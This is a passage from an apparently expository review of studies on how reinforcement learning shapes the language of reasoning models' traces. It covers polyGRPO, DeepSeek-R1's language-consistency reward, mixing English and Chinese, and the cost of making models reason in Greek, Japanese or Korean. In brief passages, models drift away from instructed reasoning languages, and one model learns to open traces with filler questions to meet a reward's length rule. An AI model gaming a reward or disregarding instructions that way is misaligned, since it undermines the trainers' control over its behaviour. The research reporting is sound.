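In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used neither the language bonus nor all-English questions. Their method, polyGRPO, uses maths questions in ten languages and has the model attempt each question five times. To make the model try many languages, four of the prompts name a randomly chosen language to reason in, and the fifth leaves the choice to the model. Each attempt earns one point for a correct answer and one for following the required format,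 whatever language the model reasons in.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was free to choose its language, it used English 47% of the time and Chinese 42% during its first pass through the questions. By the second pass, English had risen to 83%, and it remained dominant afterward. The table shows the languages the model chose for Thai and Bengali questions.

| Stage of training | Thai questions | Bengali questions |
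|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% Chinese, 41% Thai | 90% English, 8% Chinese, 2% Bengali |
| First pass | 82% Chinese, 17% English | 68% Chinese, 32% English |
| Second pass | 72% English, 28% Chinese | 97% English, 3% Chinese |
| Third pass | 99.7% English | 99.8% English |

The Thai results are the hardest to explain as a return to habit, because the model hadn't been answering Thai questions in English at all. It moved to Chinese first and then to English. This resembles the earlier three-language calculation, in which Chinese at first increased relative to English.

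The Bengali results don't fit that calculation. English fell from 90% to 32% before it recovered, which shouldn't happen if English was the most accurate language throughout. Wu and colleagues found that before training, the model was more accurate on average when told to respond in Chinese than in English. That could explain the move to Chinese, but then something must have changed to favour English during the first two passes. They suggest that uneven training data or the way the model splits text into tokens caused the return to English. They don't report accuracy by language during training, so readers can't check whether English had become more accurate.

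The model also followed the language instructions less and less. By the fifth pass it reasoned mostly in English, even though most of the prompts named another language. Ignoring the instructions did not lower its reward, since a correct answer in English earned full reward even when the prompt had asked for Thai.

These two experiments support the optimisation account better than the collapses do. A model that kept its most recent habits would have kept using a mixture of languages. But the older habits were probably still there. ExpLang fine-tuned its model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, to limit how much the model would forget. Qwen models had already learned to reason mainly in English, so returning to it may have been easier than developing a new preference. Neither team tested whether English would also return under a reward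 unrelated to correctness. The results also can't show which language a model would use if it had learned to reason equally well in two languages from the start.

### German questions, English reasoning

One result could instead suggest that English is a poor language to learn reasoning in. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Base with GRPO, each on GSM8K questions in a single language, and tested them on questions in ten languages. The copy trained on German questions averaged 71.5%, compared with 62.7% for the copy trained on English. Training on Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese or Russian questions also produced better results than training on English ones.

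The model trained on German questions seems to have reasoned mostly in English. Huang and colleagues identified the main language of each response in separate runs, which used different training problems and a six-language version of MATH-500. The German-trained model answered none of the German questions in German and only 4.8% of the Chinese questions in Chinese. The English-trained model answered 96.2% of the German questions in German and 89.0% of the Chinese questions in Chinese. In a further check on a sample of responses, English was by far the most prominent language in the German-trained model's answers.

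One simple explanation is that GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same question. When the questions are in English, nearly all the attempts are too, so GRPO can't compare English with German. The model gets better at maths but still answers a German question in German. When the questions are in German, some attempts may switch to English, and if those succeed more often, training reinforces the switch. The model can then switch to English for questions in other languages too.

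The accuracy figures from these runs fit this explanation. For the run in the last row of the table, the researchers instructed the model to use the question's language and based half of its reward on whether it did.

| Training | English questions | German questions | Japanese questions | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 62.7% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| German questions | 62.8% | 60.7% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
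| German questions, with a reward for the question's language | 62.4% | 49.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% |

The German-trained model had no advantage on English questions. Its advantage on questions in other languages disappeared when the researchers rewarded it for staying in the question's language. When they only instructed it to use the question's language, in both training and testing, it never responded to German questions in German.

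Huang and colleagues' Chinese-trained Qwen model also stopped answering Chinese questions in Chinese, whereas the smaller Qwen model in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* kept using Chinese. The models also differed in the problems they were trained on, and only the smaller one had been instruction-tuned.

But switching languages can't explain everything in the original comparison. In the GSM8K runs, the German-trained model also did better on English questions, scoring 91.0% compared with 85.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that German's complex grammar may help, but French and Japanese worked almost as well. They also suggest, more convincingly, that German helped because the model's attempts at the same question varied more in German than in English before training, which gave reinforcement learning more to choose from.

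The polyGRPO results also suggest that trying other languages may help a model learn to reason, even if it ends up using English. On GSM8K problems in 11 languages, the model that tried many languages before settling on English averaged 75.9%, while a model that used only English in its training attempts averaged 73.0%. The benefit of German questions was smaller in a larger model. When Huang and colleagues repeated their comparison with 7 billion parameters, the model trained on German questions averaged 77.0% and the one trained on English questions averaged 75.0%.

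## Mixed-language reasoning and the cost of rewarding a single language

In most of the runs described so far, reinforcement learning changed the language of whole traces. Models can also switch languages partway through a trace. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers later added a reward to prevent such switching in R1. If switching helps a model reach correct answers, suppressing it should make the model less accurate.

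### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could find. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly, and neither depended on the language of the reasoning.

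During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, while the average human competitor scored 37.8%. The traces became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown the model examples of checking its own work.

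The traces were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing came from the pretraining text, which is an explanation based on imitation. But *DeepSeek-R1* also suggests that R1 may reason in English about questions in other languages because the base model gets better results in English and Chinese. This explanation is closer to the optimisation account.

### The language-consistency reward

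When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a language-consistency reward:

*R*(language) = words in the target language / all words in the trace.

DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward, in which a correct answer is worth 1 point. Using another language for 4% of the words therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than four percentage points.

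GRPO can magnify this small penalty when the model gets every attempt at a question right. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy Chinese question are correct, but half are entirely in Chinese and half are 4% English. The total reward for correctness and language is 2.00 for each all-Chinese attempt and 1.96 for each mixed one, with a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Each all-Chinese attempt therefore gets an advantage of +1 and each mixed one gets −1. Those are the same advantages that right and wrong answers would get if half the attempts had failed.

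DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from R1's traces. It ran reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps with the reward and without it. The share of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward and gradually fell without it. Accuracy on AIME was about the same in both runs, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was slightly lower with the reward.

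The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives these results only as curves, so values read from them are approximate. The scale for language consistency runs from 86% to 100%, so even without the reward, the model kept at least roughly six words in seven in the target language. The AIME scale runs from about 45% to 63% and the programming scale from 38% to 50%. With one run of each kind, a slight difference in programming could easily be due to chance.

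Wang and colleagues cite this experiment as showing a drop in performance, which suggests that mixing languages may be useful. The maths scores hardly changed, though, so this reading is generous. The full-sized models don't settle the question either. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, but 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, below R1-Zero's 75.8%. R1 also had a supervised start and other extra training, which could explain these differences.

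DeepSeek's reinforcement learning questions were all in Chinese or English, so the reward never pushed the model to use a language other than its two strongest. In the collapse study, a similar reward for using Ukrainian lowered scores by about eight points.

### What suppressing a switch should cost

According to the imitation account, language mixing is left over from pretraining on text in two languages and doesn't help the model reason, so removing it should not lower accuracy. Accuracy should fall if reinforcement learning selected mixing because it helps, as the optimisation account holds.

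How much accuracy a model loses will depend on when researchers remove its language switches. Blocking them in a finished model takes away something it may have learned to rely on, while rewarding a single language during training gives the model time to find another way to write the same step. A model could therefore lose accuracy when researchers block its switches, yet do just as well if it trains without them.

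A loss also doesn't prove that reinforcement learning produced the switch. A model might know a theorem mainly by its English name because that is how the theorem appeared in pretraining. Forbidding that name could then cause errors even if reinforcement learning had never made the model use it more often. Useless switches can also become more common, since GRPO reinforces every token of a successful attempt, including those that didn't help. So it matters both whether the switches help and whether reinforcement learning makes them more common.

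### Which stage of training produces mixing

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested models from different training stages on the MATH-500 problems in Chinese and in English. It counted each switch between Chinese and English words, ignoring formulas. The table shows the results for the Chinese versions.

| Model | Most recent kind of training | Problems with at least one switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
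|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction tuning | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1% | 0.38% |

QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages an average of about seven times per Chinese problem. It mixed languages in 0.6% of its answers to the English versions. Li and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning suppresses language mixing and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brings it out.

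The Qwen models fit that conclusion better than the DeepSeek models do. R1-Zero should be the clearest case, because it went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but it mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, which DeepSeek had rewarded for language consistency. Li and colleagues suggest that always choosing the most probable next token may have hidden some of R1-Zero's mixing. R1-Zero's base model switched languages on 32.2% of the problems, but they disregard that figure because the model often rambled instead of stopping. They call their claim about RLVR preliminary, since most of these models also went through other kinds of training.

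They also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, through further training with GRPO. On English problems, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 86% at step 1,200 and 100% by step 1,800. At the start, mixed responses averaged a score of 0.438, compared with 0.281 for responses in one language. GRPO would favour mixing under those conditions, as the optimisation account predicts.

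Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a small sample of 64 responses at each checkpoint. At step 1,200, the few remaining single-language responses had a higher average than the mixed ones (0.611 versus 0.555), but mixing still later reached 100%. A response counted as mixed if it switched languages even once, so the figures don't show how much of the second language the model used.

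Training a model to imitate another model's outputs can increase language mixing without any reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues identified the language of each line in a trace and scored the mix with the same entropy formula that Harrasse and colleagues used for features, so a trace in one language scores 0. On logic puzzles in six languages, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.07, and the version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs averaged 0.23. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.17, and its fine-tuned version averaged 0.26. Both fine-tuned models mixed languages more than R1 itself, which scored 0.15. DeepSeek made them with supervised fine-tuning alone, so mixed traces in a reasoning model don't by themselves show that a reward selected them.

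### Does mixing go with right answers?

Models mix languages more on harder problems. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the distilled Llama model's mixing score was 0.11 on elementary maths, 0.32 on high-school maths and 0.39 on college maths. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote longer traces on harder problems, and that longer traces had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of English. The model may switch to English to get through difficult problems, or it may become less able to keep to the intended language when a problem is difficult. When QwQ-32B-Preview got stuck and switched completely to English, it often still failed.

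The largest study of this kind is *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026). Its CORE corpus contains about 14,000 traces from 17 models in 23 languages. They then fine-tuned three models in various ways and analysed 80,532 further responses in seven languages, from Hindi to Yoruba. Their statistical model allowed for differences between models, languages and questions.

In the larger set, responses dominated by English were more likely to be correct than those dominated by the language of the question. The coefficient was 0.65, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*^0.65, or about 1.9. That would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 66%.

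They also measured how evenly a trace divides its words between languages, and how often it switches. For *N* languages with shares *pᵢ*, and a trace of *n* words, the two measures are

*M* = (1 − Σ *pᵢ*²) / ((*N* − 1) Σ *pᵢ*²) and *I* = number of switches / (*n* − 1).

A more even division between languages was associated with correct answers, and frequent switching with wrong ones. Both can hold because a trace can be evenly divided without switching often. If the first half of a 1,000-word trace is in Swahili and the second half in English, *M* has its maximum value of 1 but *I* is only 0.001. If the trace changes language every five words, *M* is still 1 but *I* is about 0.2. The pattern therefore favours long stretches in each language over constant alternation.

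Some of the results differed between the two sets of traces. In CORE, switching frequency had no significant relationship with accuracy. Irregular switching was associated with wrong answers in CORE but, weakly, with right answers in the larger set. The advantage of English-dominated traces is also only a correlation. A model may write more English on the questions it handles best, and it may switch more often because it is having difficulty.

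*Logic-RL* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles and noticed Chinese in some of its traces, although the base model worked mainly in English. In one example, the model reasoned in English and then concluded in Chinese. The paper speculates that mixing might be a "hidden fallback". But according to Wang and colleagues, responses without mixing were more accurate in that study. Li and colleagues object that this finding rests on a single set of puzzles, and it too is a correlation.

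Lin and Jurgens came closer to a causal test by changing how models switch languages. Fine-tuning models to translate ordinary sentences into English, with no reasoning, made them more likely to reason mainly in English and to choose accurate words when they switched. Accuracy in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba rose by 2.26 points. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's mixed-language traces barely changed how the models switched. The translation training caused the improvement, but better switching may not be the reason, because practice in translation probably also helps a model understand the question, and misread questions account for much of the poor performance in Swahili.

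### Blocking the switches

Only some of the language switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese traces look useful. Li and colleagues point out that the English word "undefined" takes the model one token, while the two usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. Using English for this word, or for the names of mathematical ideas such as "Pythagorean identity", could plausibly help. Ending a Chinese solution with "Final Answer" looks more like a format the model copied from its training examples.

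To test whether the switches matter, the researchers stopped the model from writing English words, but not formulas, when it answered Chinese questions. On the Chinese problems in MATH-500, accuracy fell by 5.6 points from 90.6%, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better without English words.

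The MATH-500 result is the best evidence that some of the mixing is useful. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself hurt performance, as language forcing can. The exam result suggests that this harm isn't always large, and that the model switches to English on some problems where it shouldn't.

They then examined switches one at a time. At a point in a trace, they either prevented a switch the model was about to make or forced one it wasn't going to make, and let the model finish. On the exam problems, they did this at 2,670 points. In 76% of cases, switching made no difference to whether the final answer was right. It turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14% of cases and did the reverse in 10%. Changing a single word can send a long trace in a different direction, so some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

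Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether switching languages would help, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 points on the exam problems. Each exam test set had only about 24 problems, so the exam gain was less than one extra correct answer per test. Two-thirds of the network's interventions on the exam problems favoured English, even though banning English had also raised the score. These results fit the idea that a few well-chosen switches help, but the test is too small to establish it.

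### Restricting the alphabet

Wang and colleagues instead blocked whole writing systems. Three models distilled from R1 could reason only in particular scripts, such as Latin letters or Han characters, but could write the final answer in any script. The table shows average accuracy on the study's logic puzzles.

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Its own script | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
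|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |

For English, French and Chinese puzzles, restricting the model to the puzzle's own script changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point, which suggests that switching between scripts neither helped nor hurt the model much. The French result is less informative than the other two because a model restricted to Latin letters can still switch between French and English.

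The Chinese result may differ from the 5.6-point loss on MATH-500 because the models and tasks were different. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages far more than the distilled models did. Logic puzzles also need few technical terms, so a model solving them may rarely depend on English words and lose little when it can't use them.

In Hindi, accuracy fell from 35% to 5% when the models could use only Hindi script. This was mostly because they had to reason in a language they reason in badly, rather than because they couldn't mix languages. When they could use only Latin letters, accuracy rose to 59%, and allowing Han characters as well didn't improve it. If alternating between languages were itself useful, accuracy should have been highest in the less restricted settings. Instead, the models seem to have benefited from working mainly in English.

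The restrictions also had effects that are hard to explain. Allowing Hindi, Latin and Han scripts should hardly limit a model that mixes Hindi, English and Chinese, yet accuracy on Hindi puzzles rose from 35% to 48%. The equivalent setting raised accuracy on Arabic puzzles from 31% to 44%. One model reached 81% in Arabic when it could combine Arabic and Han scripts, compared with 37% and 45% when it could use only one of them, but the other two models showed nothing similar. The method must be changing something besides language switching, so the exact gains for Arabic and Hindi don't reliably measure how much mixing hurts or helps.

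### Which language the reward favours

These interventions support a limited version of the optimisation account. Some switches to English help on some maths problems, but most make no difference, and a model trained with a consistency reward seems to perform almost as well without them. There is stronger evidence that these models reason better in English than that mixing languages is useful.

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often did better on grade-school maths when it could choose its own language than when told to respond in English. This shows some value in letting the model choose, but they compared whole responses, not language switches within a reasoning trace.

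Dobler and colleagues rewarded a single language in every run, so their experiments can show how much the choice of language matters, but not how much a model loses by giving up mixing. The language bonus was half the size of the reward for a correct answer, and a model received it only when its answer was right. When they trained models on 11 languages at once, rewarding English reasoning gave accuracy 6.6 points higher than rewarding reasoning in the question's language. Developers who want readable traces may therefore lose little by discouraging mixing between English and Chinese, and considerably more by requiring a language in which the model reasons less well.

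## Training a model to reason in another language

If models reason in English because they learned from English reasoning traces, training them on traces in another language should change the language they reason in. Several teams have tried this, and some then continued with reinforcement learning. Their results show how easily the default language changes, how much accuracy is lost, and when models return to reasoning in English.

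### Where models find traces to copy

DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand example traces before any reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model solved 59.0% of the 2024 AIME problems after this training, up from the base model's 15.6%, and a first round of reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0%. A few thousand examples can therefore teach a model much of how to reason, and the model also learns to reason in the language of the examples.

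Many developers take their examples from a stronger model instead, often through public datasets. Mofakhami and colleagues note, for example, that the second release of NVIDIA's Nemotron training data has questions and answers translated into five languages but leaves the reasoning in English. A model that learns from it is trained on a German question, English reasoning and a German answer, which is the pattern in the Ukrainian coat problem.

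Pretraining data can also include machine-written reasoning. DeepSeek says it built the pretraining data for R1's base model only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not add this text deliberately, but acknowledges that the base model may have learned from other models indirectly. It also says the mathematics and code in the data exposed the model to a large amount of reasoning.

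This matters for R1-Zero, which people often treat as shaped by reinforcement learning without any examples to copy. Its base model may have already learned a style of worked answer from other models. DeepSeek released that base model's family in December 2024, when few long reasoning traces were public, so those answers were probably mostly ordinary step-by-step solutions. Base models trained since then have had many more published traces to learn from. An English habit in a new base model could therefore come partly from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, and researchers can't tell how much from the base model alone.

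### Changing only the language of the examples

Mofakhami and colleagues ran the cleanest test of imitation. They started from Tiny Aya, a base model with 3.35 billion parameters that supports about 70 languages, and trained two versions on the same material using only supervised fine-tuning. For one version, every reasoning trace was in English. The training data for the other, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, also included traces translated into 44 other languages, in most cases fewer than 5,000 per language.

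The table gives averages for questions in languages other than English. The first two columns of figures show how often the trace was mainly in the question's language.

| Task | Same language, English-trained | Same language, L2-Thinker | Score, English-trained | Score, L2-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced maths | 0.1% | 94.9% | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| Open-ended writing | 10.5% | 95.2% | 85.3 | 85.8 |
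| Following instructions | 7.9% | 96.8% | 52.8 | 50.7 |
| Physical common sense | 28.4% | 98.3% | 72.3 | 70.7 |
| Cultural knowledge | 15.2% | 93.8% | 42.6 | 39.8 |

On grade-school maths, the share rose from 0.8% to 96.5%. The training used no reward, so imitation alone is enough to produce either default. Accuracy fell only slightly, except on advanced maths, where the score fell by two-fifths.

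The model seems to have learned a general rule of reasoning in the user's language rather than 44 separate habits. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained the model on example traces in different numbers of languages, then tested it on grade-school maths in languages without example traces. It reasoned in the question's language 14% of the time after learning from one language besides English, 35% after two and 60% after ten.

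Training examples without reasoning also helped. When ordinary multilingual questions and answers made up 10% of the training data, the share of reasoning in the question's language rose from 46% to 89% for languages without example traces, and accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. Above roughly 30%, the model increasingly answered without reasoning. When L2-Thinker doesn't use the question's language, it generally reasons in English.

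The Tiny Aya team began with a base model, which had no reasoning habit to unlearn. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* started with finished models that already reasoned in English: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The researchers trained small sets of added weights on about 59,000 Greek reasoning examples and a similar number of examples without reasoning. Commercial models wrote most of the reasoning traces by solving each problem from scratch in Greek, and the researchers kept only those that reached the known answer.

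Before this training, none of Qwen's traces on 1,000 Greek questions had at least 90% of its letters in Greek. Most mixed Greek with an English framework. After one pass through the new examples, between 97.4% and 98.1% of traces met the 90% threshold, depending on the model. The training thus changed an English default that had remained after the developers' own reinforcement learning.

### A default that ignores instructions

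Training a model to reason in a new language by default can make it ignore instructions to use another. In an earlier version of the Greek experiment, every reasoning example was in Greek. The researchers then gave the resulting Qwen model 1,000 Greek questions and told it to reason in English. It did so on none of them, although the original model had obeyed every time. The trained model could still reason in English, and did so on 99.3% of English questions. It had learned to reason in the language of the question and disregard the instruction.

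The researchers tried to fix this by pairing each Greek example with its English original. When told to reason in English about Greek questions, the retrained Qwen model did so 44.8% of the time and gpt-oss 62.5%, although gpt-oss had done so 95% of the time after training on Greek examples alone. Both Nemotron models remained at zero. When told to reason in Greek about English questions, all four models did so at least 83% of the time. The researchers have no explanation for the differences between models.

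These failures look like habit. The models could reason in English and were directly asked to, yet they followed the pattern in their examples. A model's failure to switch from its usual language is therefore weak evidence that it reasons badly in the requested one.

### What the switch costs

In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) used far more data. They translated about 2.5 million English examples, including the reasoning, into German, French, Italian and Spanish, producing roughly 11 billion tokens per language. They then fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B and OpenThinker3-7B, which had both reasoned only in English.

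Fine-tuning moved 72% to 97% of the reasoning into the target language, but accuracy fell. OpenThinker lost 25 to 34 points on maths and science. The team then ran a variant of GRPO on 20,000 maths problems per language, rewarding correct answers, use of the target language and proper formatting, and penalising repetition. After this training, all the reasoning was in the target language. The table shows average scores on six tests in that language for the original model reasoning in English, the fine-tuned model, and the model after reinforcement learning.

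| Language | SmolLM3-3B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 → 55.8 → 63.7 | 59.9 → 42.6 → 60.7 |
| Italian | 64.9 → 64.6 → 70.2 | 63.3 → 44.2 → 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 → 62.5 → 63.0 | 69.9 → 51.7 → 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 → 60.9 → 61.8 | 67.9 → 45.4 → 58.7 |

On average, the new models match or exceed English reasoning in German and Italian, as Gurgurov and colleagues conclude, but half of the tests measure reading and general knowledge. On maths and science alone, OpenThinker stayed below its original score in all four languages, by 3 to 4 points in German and Italian, 15 in French and 21 in Spanish. In the team's table, reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance lost to fine-tuning only for OpenThinker in French. It recovered about a third or less in the other three Spanish and French cases, although the team writes that it recovered most of the loss in both languages.

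The comparison also somewhat favors the new languages, because the original models had none of the extra training. When the team fine-tuned SmolLM3 on the English version of the same data, its average score on English tests rose from 74.3 to 77.0. It would be fairer to compare the German model with one that had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in English.

The Greek study suggests a smaller drop in accuracy, but its results are noisy. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 73.7% on the Greek questions, compared with 80.6% for the original. But when the researchers trained one configuration three times with different random seeds, the scores differed by up to 7.7 points. The fine-tuned model also left out the required answer line on about a quarter of questions, which lowered its score but isn't evidence that it reasoned worse. In a controlled comparison on the same items, with the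 answer language fixed, changing the language of the reasoning trace made a difference of 1.4 points, well within chance.

Reinforcement learning corrected much of the formatting, cutting the share of responses without the answer line from 24.1% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards left it at 22.1%. The model had already learned to reason in Greek by imitation, and reinforcement learning corrected faults left over from that training. Adding a reward for following instructions about the reasoning language helped less. It raised compliance with "reason in English" from 44.8% to 53.9%, short of the researchers' 60% target.

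Rewards for correct answers do little when a model is very weak in a language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, made Qwen3 models reason in 17 African languages. Qwen3-8B solved 19.4% of problems in at least one of 12 attempts before training with GRPO, which rewards correct answers, and 19.2% afterwards. When the model instead learned from a copy of itself that was given the English question and solution, the figure rose to 23.6%. The copy scored every token of the model's own attempts, whereas a reward at the end of an attempt does not show which step went wrong.

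### When a language reward has nothing to reinforce

Jinnai's Japanese study shows that a model's reasoning language may not change at all if too few of its attempts earn a reward. He wanted a model that always reasoned in Japanese, so he tried the same training on Qwen3-8B and on its Swallow version, which had extra Japanese pretraining.

Jinnai first fine-tuned both models briefly on reasoning traces translated into Japanese, stopping early so that the models would develop their own style later. He then used GRPO with separate rewards for proper formatting, a Japanese trace and a correct answer. For the Swallow model, he added a stricter stage that required a correct answer in the right format.

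The Swallow model was reasoning in Japanese within a few hundred steps. In the final tests, every trace contained Japanese, even when the question was in English. Qwen3-8B's reasoning language hardly changed. After 4,000 steps, 6 of the 192 traces that Jinnai inspected contained any Japanese, and the same was true of 6 of 192 after 15,000 steps. All of these traces came from questions that explicitly asked for Japanese.

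Jinnai concludes that the Japanese pretraining and the language reward were "jointly necessary". He explains that a reward can strengthen only what a model already does. He used groups of four attempts in this stage. If one trace in 1,000 were spontaneously in Japanese, only about 0.4% of groups would contain one, so even a large bonus would rarely have any effect.

The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning mattered for a similar reason. Without it, all the attempts in a batch earned identical rewards 58% of the time on average, so the model could learn nothing from them. Fine-tuning first kept that figure below 7%.

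Two details weaken the conclusion about pretraining. After training the Swallow model on Japanese text, its developers trained it further on data that included the dataset from which Jinnai drew his examples, so it differed from Qwen3-8B in more than the Japanese text. The original Qwen3-8B already used some Japanese in at least a third of its traces on Japanese questions. If many of the 192 inspected traces were for Japanese questions, the lack of spontaneous Japanese is hard to explain by pretraining alone.

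Jinnai's Japanese-reasoning model was competitive with the English-reasoning ones on most English tests but did worse on science and maths questions in Japanese. He suspects this is because most of the training problems were in English. Reasoning in Japanese did not help with Japanese culture either. The model scored 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, compared with 97.9% for the Swallow model. It also did worse on moral questions translated from English, so Jinnai attributes the decline to training that concentrated on maths, code and logic.

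Reinforcement learning also left the model with an odd habit of starting its traces with a question about whether it is permitted to solve the problem, which happens in 84.8% of them. Jinnai had given no reward to traces shorter than ten tokens, and he suspects that the model learned to use the question as easy filler.

Jinnai also refers to a reversion to English but reports no separate measurement of it. He writes that distant languages appear to need "persistent optimization pressure". The nearest evidence is that Qwen3-8B kept reasoning in English while he was rewarding Japanese. He doesn't say whether the stricter second stage still required Japanese, so we can't tell from the Swallow run whether the model's new default would last without a reward.

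### Holding the question's language with a strict reward

Models don't always need extra Japanese pretraining to reason in Japanese. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two of DeepSeek's R1-distilled Qwen models on maths questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, initially answered 0.7% of the Japanese questions entirely in Japanese. After fine-tuning on example traces and then reinforcement learning with a strict language reward, it did so 98.7% of the time. A version that skipped the fine-tuning reached 99.2%.

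Their reward was

*R* = −1 if the format or language is wrong, and otherwise *c* × (1 + *m*),

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term *m*, between 0 and 1, measures how many of the intermediate results in the model's own English solution also appear in the new trace, as judged by another DeepSeek model. A correct answer reasoned in English therefore scores −1, while a wrong answer reasoned in Japanese scores 0. No advantage in accuracy can make English worthwhile.

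This reward also lets the model learn from rare attempts in Korean, even wrong ones. If one attempt in a group of eight is in Korean and wrong, and the other seven are in English, the Korean attempt has an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, and each English one has about −0.38. The model therefore learns to write Korean before it can solve the problem in Korean. Jinnai's reward also gave credit for the language, but a correct English trace still earned the other two parts of the reward. The difference in rewards, the larger groups and the choice of starting model could all help explain why Zhang's team succeeded without extra pretraining.

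Zhang and colleagues say their method almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy, because the trained models outscore the originals. But they score lower than models the team trained for correct answers alone, which were free to reason in English. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 57.2% across the five languages after one round of training and 61.8% after two, compared with 65.9% for the version free to use English. The smaller model scored 35.6% after one round and 42.7% after two, compared with 50.0%.

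A gentler reward, which gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language, worked only in part. Using English still earned more reward whenever it raised accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points. The smaller model stopped using any of the five languages. The larger one kept using French, Portuguese, Japanese and Thai in at least 90% of responses when each was the target, but it never used Korean, the language it had used least before reinforcement learning.

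### Does the new default survive training for correct answers?

Zhang's team first fine-tuned the models on about 20,000 responses in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The smaller model then answered 50% of French questions and 54% of Portuguese ones entirely in the question's language. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, that share was zero in all five languages, while average accuracy across them rose from 19% to 50%.

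The change also affected languages that were absent from the reinforcement learning questions. Spanish fell from 43% to zero, but Chinese fell only from 78% to 55%, and in the larger model it stayed at about 85%. These models already reasoned well in Chinese, but reasoning in Chinese was also one of their strongest habits, so either account could explain why it lasted.

In the Greek study, the fine-tuned Qwen model still reasoned in Greek by default after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained it using GRPO with rewards for correct answers, proper formatting and finishing within the token limit, but no reward for language and no KL penalty. Greek traces made up 98.0% of the total before GRPO and 98.2% after. The researchers say this contradicts earlier reports of collapse, though only for a run of this size and kind.

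English had far more chance to spread in Zhang's run than in the Greek run. The Greek run used 2,000 prompts with eight attempts at each, or 16,000 attempts, and updated only a small set of added weights. Zhang's team used 15,000 questions with eight attempts at each and made 15 passes, for about 1.8 million attempts. Their model also started with a substantial mix of languages across its attempts. If half the attempts at a French question are in French and half in English, about 99% of groups of eight contain both languages. If 98% of attempts are in Greek, only about 15% of groups contain anything else, and some of those other attempts mix languages instead of using only English.

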